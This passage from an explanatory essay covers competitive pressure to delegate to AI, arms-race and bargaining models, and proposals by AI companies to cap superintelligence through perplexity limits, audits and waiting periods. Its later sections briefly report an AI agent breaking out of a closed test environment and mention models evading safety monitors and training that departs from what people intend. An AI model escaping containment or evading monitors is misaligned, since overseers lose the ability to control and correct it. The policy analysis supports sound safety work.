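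Christiano expects persuasion to be the hardest part to decouple. People need to hear arguments and experiences other than their own, but every conversation is also a chance to mislead. If Alice and Bob are trying to agree on the future, each gains by becoming cleverer sooner and winning the other over, which may push them to use AI they don't trust. They could deliberate separately, but then they would learn nothing from each other, and one of them might become hostile before they met again. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, if they can tell manipulation from honest argument. A slow thinker who loses this contest may keep all their resources but end up using them for someone else's purposes.

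The balance of power may also shift before people reach an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with nine tenths of everything, and each would be content with half. At the start, both would promise to share. But if they take 20 years to work out the terms and the contest ends in five, the winner no longer needs the deal. Christiano suggests that they could agree not to find out who is winning until they have finished negotiating, though he admits that such ideas are strange.

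In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), the political scientist Robert Powell found a similar difficulty in a general model of bargaining. Large, rapid shifts in relative power make bargaining wasteful even when neither side has hidden information. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate the effect on human decisions, it describes the past hundred years with the same inventions but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. It concludes that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration starts. Alice and Bob would therefore do well to agree quickly to share, and work out the details later.

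Decoupling would also remove a useful check on bad reasoning. At present, a community that keeps making factual mistakes tends to lose resources to others that make fewer. If its share were safe however badly it reasoned, it could waste that share on a project that nobody really likes. Christiano finds this a little frightening but still favours decoupling, perhaps with some harmless competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because competition does much more to correct mistakes about how to win than mistakes about what is worth having.

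### Waste that everyone regrets, and values that lose

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, asked in a 2025 talk whether good values can survive competition even if AI does exactly what its owners want. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive, but people's values could still prevail if AI works for them, as decoupling requires.

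Competition can leave everyone worse off than an available alternative. Two powers might race across the universe, each burning much of what it finds to stay ahead, although both would rather go slower. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help them agree to stop the waste, since both want it to stop. Ines and Paul face a domestic version of the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma where both delegate reluctantly.

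Other values lose because of their content. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would find that absurd. Nobody can strike a deal with the locust to stop, because burning through resources is its goal.

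Carlsmith suggests that agents who reflect less, or take less care, might have an advantage of this second kind. If two powers both value reflection and race only because they fear each other, a reliable agreement gives them both what they want. But if one of them is happy to decide quickly, it gives up nothing by racing and has no reason to sign. Ines and Paul were in that position when she lost 5 by giving up the decision and he lost 40. The slow side then has to compensate the fast one for slowing down, force it to slow down, or accept the penalty.

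A government could use force to ban locust-like agents, or to limit growth and the build-up of weapons, but the same controls could produce tyranny or a world that stops learning. Carlsmith compares this approach to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locusts.

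A commenter on Carlsmith's talk was less worried, estimating an 80 per cent chance that defence would have the advantage in space. On that estimate, ignoring the locusts would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people make such claims about space warfare. Even if defence has the advantage, it protects only what a group already holds, and the commenter pointed out that a race to launch the first space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect for longer.

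### Wanting enough and wanting more than a rival

How much a slow power loses depends on the shape of its preferences. Suppose two powers share all the world's resources, which we can call 100 units. The first kind of power wants *enough*. With s units its satisfaction, in per cent, is

100 · s / (s + 1)

so the first few units matter a great deal and the last few hardly at all. Another kind wants as much as possible and values every unit equally. A third kind cares only about its lead, which is its own resources minus its rival's.

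| Units held | Wants enough | Wants as much as possible | Wants a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 98 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 91 | 10 | −80 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | −98 |

If both powers want enough, an even division leaves each 98 per cent satisfied, compared with 99 per cent if it owned everything. If both want a lead over the other, their scores always add up to zero, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

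Now suppose the powers could fight for everything with even odds. Powers that want enough would score about 50 on average, so they would much rather divide the resources. Powers that want as much as possible would be indifferent if the war destroyed nothing. If it destroyed a fifth of the resources, they would average 40 and also prefer to divide. Powers that want a lead would average zero in every case. The destruction would shrink the winner's lead and the loser's deficit equally, so on average neither has a reason to avoid the war.

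A power that only wants enough loses little by deciding slowly. If its holdings fall from 50 units to 10 while its rival speeds ahead, it loses seven points of satisfaction. A power that wants as much as possible would lose 40 points, and one that wants a lead would lose 80.

Being easily satisfied also makes a power easy to exploit. In one of Christiano's eleven failures, a minority with 1 per cent of the world threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't usefully copy the threat. If the majority is easily satisfied, yielding lowers its satisfaction only from 99 to 98, so it might well give in, but other minorities would then see that threats work.

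### Why states watch each other's gains

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether states care about absolute gains, meaning their own, or relative gains, meaning how their gains compare with those of rivals. Liberals mostly assumed that governments care about absolute gains and can therefore cooperate. Realists assumed that governments care about relative gains and will refuse a profitable deal that helps a rival more. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, changed the debate with a model in which concern for relative gains comes from the constraints that states face. The model produces both schools' predictions as special cases without assuming that states want different things.

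*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay, concludes that concern for relative gains needs explaining, for instance by whether attack is easier than defence. A government that wants only safe and comfortable citizens may still worry about its neighbour's growth, because the neighbour could use its wealth to invade. Ines's savings on boilers threatened Paul in the same way once she could use them to outbid him.

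The essay also observes that the prisoner's dilemma stops being the right model once either side could destroy the other. Rivals who meet repeatedly can restrain each other by threatening to retaliate, but a permanently defeated country cannot carry out that threat. If a lead in AI could be that decisive, repeated interaction would do little to keep states from racing.

Weapons can create rivalry even between states that know each other's intentions. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that use arms both to deter attack and to get their way in disputes. They can agree to arm less, but only down to a limit, which Fearon calls the "war constraint". When a state spends money on deterrence, peace becomes less valuable to it and attacking becomes relatively more attractive, so its rival needs more arms too.

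The number of rivals may also matter. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved. For example, suppose a trade deal gives country A 10 and country B 12, and A judges it by its own gain minus the average gain of all other countries. If B is the only other country, A scores −2 and refuses. If there are nine more countries that gain nothing, the average gain of the others is 1.2, so A scores 8.8 and accepts.

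In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Snidal defended this result with a further proof. Mosher later argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003) that it depends on two inaccurate assumptions. The example also relies on A comparing itself with the average of the other countries. If B is the only country strong enough to threaten A, A has good reason to compare itself with B alone, however many others there are. The race for the most advanced AI looks more like this case, because the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries.

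### Races for superintelligence

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a weight, ψ. If ψ is zero, the country ignores its rival, and if ψ is one, it cares only about the gap. Suppose two countries each have a capability of 100, and another year of development adds 20.

| The country's security | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 |
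|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Both continue | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| It pauses, its rival continues | 100 | 40 | −20 |

Pausing alone always leaves the country 20 points below where it would have been if it had raced. When ψ is zero, all 20 points are a forgone gain, because the country keeps the security it had. When ψ is one, all 20 are a penalty for restraint, and racing only stops the country from falling behind. When ψ is a half, 10 points are a forgone gain and 10 are a penalty.

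Catalini and colleagues describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which countries cut safety to the minimum. But their security formula doesn't include the danger of losing control of AI. By that formula, two countries with a ψ of 0.5 are better off racing, at 60 each, than pausing together, at 50. The race becomes a dilemma only when we add the danger. They leave it out on the grounds that governments see defeat by a rival as immediate and loss of control as a later problem. That may describe some governments, but leaving the danger out largely assumes the conclusion that safety loses.

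Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the risk of losing control of AI in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* and find that self-interest can favour a pause. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, which means developing it more slowly but with full safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance, based on surveys of AI researchers, that it loses control of its AI, in which case both states lose C.

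For evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give these thresholds for C:

| Winner's advantage W | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
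| 0.3 | Always | C above 2.0 |

If W is 1 and C is below 1.6, both states race. If C is above 8.9, both pause without needing an agreement. In between, each wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. When the winner's advantage is smaller, the danger doesn't have to seem as great for a pause to be worthwhile. A credible promise that the loser would share the benefits and keep its independence could therefore encourage a pause as much as new evidence of danger would.

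Unequal states may choose differently from each other. Suppose W is 1 and the leading state would have a 90% chance of winning if both went at the same speed. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This lowers the leader's chance of winning to about two thirds, but the leader accepts that because it has more to fear from an accident than from its rival.

These results depend on how much worse governments think it would be to lose control of AI than to lose the race. When W is 1, losing the race safely is worth zero and losing control is worth −C. A government that thought subjugation as bad as extinction would therefore set C at zero and race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find lagging behind unacceptable might tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue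 that concern is growing and cite a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, but this does not show that American leaders fear an accident more than they fear China.

The model also gives more support to a slower race than to a lasting ban, because one state eventually wins even when both pause. The states also choose only once, whereas in reality a state could pause this year and resume in secret the next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models part of this problem in AI races by making a firm's internal progress visible only after a delay.

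### How much of the world does rank require?

Most people who want status want to be something like a respected doctor or the best player in a chess club, not to rule others, and a community can offer such positions with very few resources. Catalini and colleagues expect people to compete more for status as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, often over things they make scarce themselves, such as proof that a human made something. A small town can create that kind of scarcity as easily as a large country. Separate communities also create more top positions, since a thousand towns that each hold a chess championship have a thousand champions instead of one.

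A slow community might therefore let faster rivals take nearly everything else. If the world economy grew by 10 per cent a year, 1 per cent of it would be as large as today's entire economy after about 48 years. A community that wanted only enough, and could keep that 1 per cent, would then be as satisfied as if it owned the whole world today.

This answer works well for people whose rivals are their neighbours, but people also compare their country with others. A local champion in a slow community who watches faster societies on a screen may feel left behind, and talented young people may leave for places where success counts for more. A community's own prizes also can't replace a holy site or a stretch of coast that outsiders can buy.

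Some people also have what Christiano calls "meddling preferences", which are preferences about what happens outside their community. Someone who wants to end cruelty to animals everywhere can't achieve it with 1 per cent of the world. People with such aims need influence over others, so they lose more by falling behind than people who only want to be left alone.

Even people who only want to be left alone need their neighbours to leave them alone. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a community with 1 per cent of the world's resources could protect itself and take as long as it liked over everything else. If attack takes fewer, the community would need to match its rivals' weapons or find a stronger ally. Even a town that wanted only its own chess champion might then have to hand its defence to AI as quickly as its enemies did.

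## What can make restraint affordable?

A town that hands its defence to AI only because its enemies have done so would be better off if neither it nor they had. Ines and Paul are in the same position when both delegate reluctantly. One remedy is decoupling, in which trusted AI competes on people's behalf while they think. Other remedies change the contest, for instance by limiting what rivals may do or making the prize matter less.

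### A rule the players wanted

In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Ted Green, a Boston ice hockey player who wasn't wearing a helmet. Most professionals kept playing without helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), by the economist Thomas Schelling, discusses the case and quotes a player who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one because the other players didn't. The player said nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one.

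Many players believed that wearing a helmet put them at a slight disadvantage. If everyone plays without one, nobody gains an advantage and the injuries remain. Similarly, when Ines and Paul each lose 10 by giving up a decision, both delegate and net 15, but a rule against agents would give them 25 each. Both could therefore vote for the rule, even though neither would hold back without it.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for new players. Players who already had contracts could choose whether to wear one, which softened the opposition. The last player without a helmet retired in 1997.

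A joint limit is harder to agree on when people differ in how much they mind delegating. Suppose again that giving up the decision costs Ines 5 and Paul 40. Without a rule, she delegates and nets 77.6, while he holds back and nets 0.83. A ban on delegating would give them 25 each. Ines would lose more than twice as much as Paul gained, so he could not compensate her for agreeing to it out of his gain. Such limits suit contests in which most people delegate against their own wishes. These contests may be common, since more than twice as many players in the chip-trading experiment preferred an AI that advised them as preferred one that acted for them.

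A limit can also fail because one party stays out. Suppose ten families want the beach house and nine promise to decide at human pace. If the tenth uses an agent with a tenfold advantage, it wins 90 per cent of the time, and each of the others wins about 1 per cent. Schelling asked how small a group can be and still gain by cooperating when nobody else does. In this contest, if delegating costs each family 0.5, the group gains only if all ten families join.

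A limit therefore works only if there is something to measure, a way to check it, and no strong rival that is not bound by it. Hockey's helmet rule was an easy case because a referee can see a bare head from across the rink, and the only rival major league in North America closed in the year the rule began.

### Taxing the rivalry

Frank has long preferred taxes to bans, because a tax lets people who badly want something go on buying it. He proposes a *progressive consumption tax*, which taxes what a family spends, measured as its income minus its savings, at a rate that rises with spending. A family that earned €80,000 and saved €20,000 spent €60,000. With a tax-free allowance of, say, €30,000, it pays tax on the other €30,000. At a top rate of 100 per cent, a rich family that wants to add a €1 million wing to its house needs €2 million. Frank expects such families to build smaller wings,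 and if they all do, none of their houses drops in rank.

The contest model gives the same result. Suppose a tax doubles the cost of effort for both Ines and Paul. Their odds depend only on the ratio of their costs, so each still has an even chance. Each cuts effort from 25 units to 12.5 but still spends 25, half of it in tax. They are as well off as before, and the government has collected 12.5 from each. If it returns the money, each nets 37.5.

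This does much less for Paul if Ines delegates and he does not, because doubling both costs leaves her advantage at tenfold and he still wins only 9 per cent of the time. An equal charge on each unit of effort would help him more. If the charge is 1, a unit costs Ines 1.1 and Paul 2, so his chance of winning rises to 35 per cent and his net gain rises from 0.83 to 12.6. A fee for every job application would work roughly this way. Paul, who writes three applications a month, would hardly notice it, but somebody whose agent sends three hundred would. The fee would also burden applicants without money, so it would have to be small or refundable.

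Taxing effort is a bad idea if the effort benefits bystanders enough. When both rivals use agents, they put in 500 units of effort at a cost of 0.1 each. The tax cuts this to 250 units and saves 25 in wasted resources. If each unit is also worth 0.1 to bystanders, as it might be in a race to find a cure, they lose 25, which cancels the saving. If each unit is worth more than that to them, the tax does net harm. A legislator would have to know which contests have useful by-products, and contestants have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

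Taxes also fall on absolute goods. In the earlier example of a damp house, the owner at human pace put in 25 units of effort and netted 25. If a tax doubles the cost, the owner puts in about 10 units and nets 8.6. Even if the government returns the tax, the owner ends up with only 18.9, because there was no rivalry to restrain and the tax discouraged a useful repair. Frank's allowance protects ordinary spending on food and heating, but a rich family would pay the same rate on an expensive operation as on a yacht unless the law listed exceptions.

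The tax also has a gap where power is concerned, because it exempts savings, and savers pull ahead in the contest for long-run influence. A dynasty that lived modestly and invested everything else would pay very little.

### Making speed worthless

Traders on stock exchanges race one another because exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions* instead. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, such as a tenth of a second. During each interval, traders send in, change or cancel their orders without seeing one another's. When the interval ends, the exchange finds the price at which supply matches demand, and all trades happen at that price. Unmatched orders can wait for the next auction.

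Suppose news makes a share worth £10.05 while a trader's offer to sell at £10 still stands. Under the present rules, the fastest firm buys at £10 and gains five pence. In a batch auction, every firm that sees the news before the interval ends can bid. Their bids push the price up towards £10.05, so the trader who posted the old offer gets most of the extra five pence. A lead of ten millionths of a second matters only if the news arrives in the last ten millionths of a second of the interval, which happens about one time in ten thousand.

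There is little evidence from actual use. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Its experience shows that a large market can run this way. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe has run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second since 2015, but they operate beside continuous trading, where the races go on. Many traders came to these auctions after European rules restricted one form of trading out of public view. Neither case shows what would happen if a whole market switched from continuous trading to batches.

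Exchanges also have little reason to change, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data to the firms that compete on speed. An exchange that switched alone could lose customers to the others, so a regulator might have to require them all to switch at once.

An interval of a tenth of a second is too short for a person to think. It has to last as long as a human decision takes, as it already does in some markets. When several buyers are interested in a house in Scotland, the seller's solicitor commonly sets a closing date for sealed offers. British universities must give equal consideration to every application that arrives by a January deadline.

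Such deadlines protect Paul from agents that answer first, but not from agents that use the time to prepare a better bid. A long wait also burdens sellers who need money quickly.

### Catching hidden help

An organiser who wants a contest between unaided people has to detect help during the contest. Chess organisers scan players for phones, delay the broadcast of games and compare players' moves with a chess program's. Comparison works best against a player who cheats on every move. Strong players have said that one or two hints per game would be enough, and so little help leaves hardly any statistical trace, so organisers rely heavily on controlling the playing area.

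Exams are easier to control in a hall than at home. In December 2025 the ACCA, a British body that qualifies accountants, announced that nearly all candidates would have to sit its exams in person from March 2026, because cheating methods were outpacing its online safeguards. This protects honest candidates but requires everyone to travel.

Essays and job applications are harder to police, because people write them unobserved and organisers can inspect only the text. OpenAI withdrew an early detector in July 2023. In the company's own tests, it had recognised 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. If 100 of 1,000 students used AI, such a detector would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 who did not. No school could fairly punish anyone on that evidence, because about three quarters of the students flagged would be innocent.

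Detectors of AI-written prose have improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that the best commercial one they tested very rarely mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on passages of medium length or longer. But even a perfect detector would miss a student who asked a machine for the argument and then wrote the prose themselves. An examiner who wants to know whether the student can construct an argument has to watch them do it.

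A ban that nobody can enforce is worse for Paul than no ban, because it gives people willing to cheat an advantage over those who, like him, obey it. If the organisers can't detect AI help, they would do better to allow it openly and judge something else.

### Lowering the stakes

People compete partly because institutions make them. In *Pitting People Against Each Other*, the philosopher Hussain (2020) imagines two patients who need a kidney when only one is available. A hospital could hold a lottery or give the kidney to the winner of a tennis match. The kidney is equally scarce either way, but only in the match can a patient get it by beating the other. Hussain concludes that scarcity creates opposed interests and that institutions turn them into rivalry. The same holds for positional goods. If people valued houses for being bigger than their neighbours' and received them by lottery, size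 would still confer status, but people couldn't compete for bigger houses.

In the contest model, a lottery is a contest with a decisiveness of zero. Ines and Paul each have an even chance, spend nothing and net 50 on average, and an AI agent would help neither of them. But a lottery ignores how much people need the prize and what they would do with it. If the house were worth 100 to Ines and 20 to Paul, Paul would still win it half the time. Ines could then buy it from him, but the outcome would again depend on money. Dutch medical schools long used a compromise, a lottery in which better school grades improved an applicant's chances. This keeps some reward for effort and makes a small lead less decisive.

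Hussain objects to contests for essential goods that people can't opt out of. He doesn't want to abolish competition altogether, because he thinks it can develop talent and put capable people in important posts. His main example is a country that weakens its public health service, so people must earn enough to buy insurance. If there are fewer jobs than applicants, everyone who gets a job takes health cover away from someone else, and has a strong reason not to think about it.

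Such a change would make an absolute good depend on position. Paul's medical care does not get worse when Ines becomes healthier, but it does if she gets the only job that comes with insurance before he can. An applicant who took time to deliberate would then risk his family's health.

The reverse change lowers the penalty for restraint. Suppose a job is worth 100 to each of two applicants, and 70 of that is health insurance. If the government insures everybody, they compete for only the remaining 30. If one applicant delegates and gains a tenfold advantage, the penalty for the one who doesn't falls from 24.2 to 7.3. Both might also stop delegating. If each would lose 20 by handing over the decision, both still do so when the stake is 100, and end up with 5 each. When the stake is 30, neither gains by delegating, whatever the other does, and each nets 7.5 plus the insurance.

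The taxes that fund the insurance have the drawbacks described above. Applicants also have less reason to work for a prize of 30 than for one of 100. Less work is a gain if it only means less time spent polishing cover letters, but some of that work might have made them better nurses, and losing it would do harm.

A government can't give everyone a beach house, but it can sometimes lower the stakes of the contest for one by improving the next best option. If the town opened a public path to the water and built some changing huts, Paul could swim without owning the beach house, which might then be worth only 30 more to him than a house further inland. Hirsch's problem of crowding would limit this effect, because the path would also bring other swimmers.

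### More ladders to climb

Rivalry may also soften if people can pursue more kinds of success. In a 2025 paper on status contests, whose abstract appears on Marginal Revolution, the economist Vlad Tarko predicts that markets will split the worst kinds of positional good into competing hierarchies and eliminate some altogether. He also expects markets to turn harmful contests for status into more useful contests for prestige. Hirsch was far less optimistic and thought growth would make positional competition worse. Tarko blames governments for often propping up monopoly hierarchies. For instance, if a state recruited all its senior officials from one college, every ambitious family would have to compete for places there.

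The arithmetic partly supports Tarko. If ten equal rivals compete for one prize of 100, they spend 90 in total and net 1 each. If the prize is split into five prizes of 20, with two rivals for each, they spend 50 in total and net 5 each, although the combined value of the prizes is unchanged. The gain is far greater if people value a smaller prize, such as being the best baker in town, as much as they valued the single prize.

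That calculation depends on people sticking to one ladder. A person has time to excel at only one or two things, which leaves room for others, but someone with a team of AI agents might enter all five contests at once. Where agents can do the work, adding ladders protects slow people only if each ladder has its own rule about machine help. The bakers, for example, could require contestants to knead the dough themselves.

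New status hierarchies don't reduce competition for goods in fixed supply, such as houses by the water. Hierarchies also don't stay separate if people in one earn much more than people in the others. A town can honour its slow, careful cabinetmakers, but it will struggle to keep them if only the owners of AI businesses can afford to live there.

### Limiting superintelligence

Leading AI companies are now discussing limits they would jointly accept. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes *relative to people* in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

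OpenAI's stated reason for wanting limits is that cautious companies will lose ground unless everyone follows the same rules, Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). When an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman sound much like Schelling's hockey player, but their proposal is still far from a helmet rule. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

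They did suggest a measure called *perplexity*, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model that could always narrow the next word down to two equally likely options would have a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call *loss*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for perplexity a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he also published the company's scores. He acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so the proposal put the company at some disadvantage.

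The measure has a serious gap. Companies train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining* it learns to predict text, and in *reinforcement learning* it practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback on the results. Loss reflects only the first stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index of overall capability:

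| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on perplexity set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything the company released until the end of 2025. The same limit would be more restrictive now, because pretraining has begun to improve quickly again.

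Kaplan also fears that companies would respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, he thinks this carries a greater risk of AI departing from what people intend, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. The limit would then shift competition to another kind of effort, possibly a more dangerous one, as any rule that covers only one kind does.

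Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies divide it differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warned that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's for this reason. OpenAI staff answered that the adjustment was easy. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would mostly solve the problem.

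### Can anyone check it?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays about as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing one, but it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but they say that to catch subtler ones, skilled auditors would have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

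Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters, but they are not obviously harder to game. In an exchange under his post, Davidmanheim judged pretraining perplexity harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but not sufficient on its own.

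The last item on Kaplan's list has already been tried. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

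The rivalry that makes a limit desirable also makes it hard to check, because competitors may learn something from proof that a company is complying. A hockey player, by contrast, can show the referee a helmet without giving anything away. Inspectors who see a company's secrets but do not publish them can solve part of the problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. That could satisfy the companies if they trust one another's inspectors, but the public would have to take the inspectors' word for a lot.

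Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect that people would notice gross cheating and that a weak standard could be improved later. This seems right as long as nobody assumes the first version is safe. A rule that slowed pretraining but drove every company into heavier reinforcement learning could be worse than no rule, which is a reason to include Kaplan's other measures from the start.

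### How long can the leaders wait?

The third condition is that no strong rival stays outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues worry about research that companies continue but don't use while the limit holds. If it were stolen or leaked, an outsider would advance quickly. A member that broke the agreement could also use it to make up most of the progress it had given up. They would therefore limit improvements in training methods as well as models, although a method is much harder to inspect than a finished model.

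A national law could deal with outsiders at home, but it would not bind a foreign competitor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit among the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for legislation. Amodei also suggests that companies wait a fixed number of days after training a powerful new model before they use it for AI research. A waiting period is easier to measure than a model's intelligence, though inspectors would have to confirm that nobody inside the company had started early.

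Companies can also hold back a little on their own. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November. A leader can do this and stay ahead as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. If the strongest outsider is a year behind and keeps its pace, the leaders can wait six months together and still be six months ahead. But if someone steals their methods and the outsider is then only three months behind, the same wait would leave the leaders three months behind the outsider.
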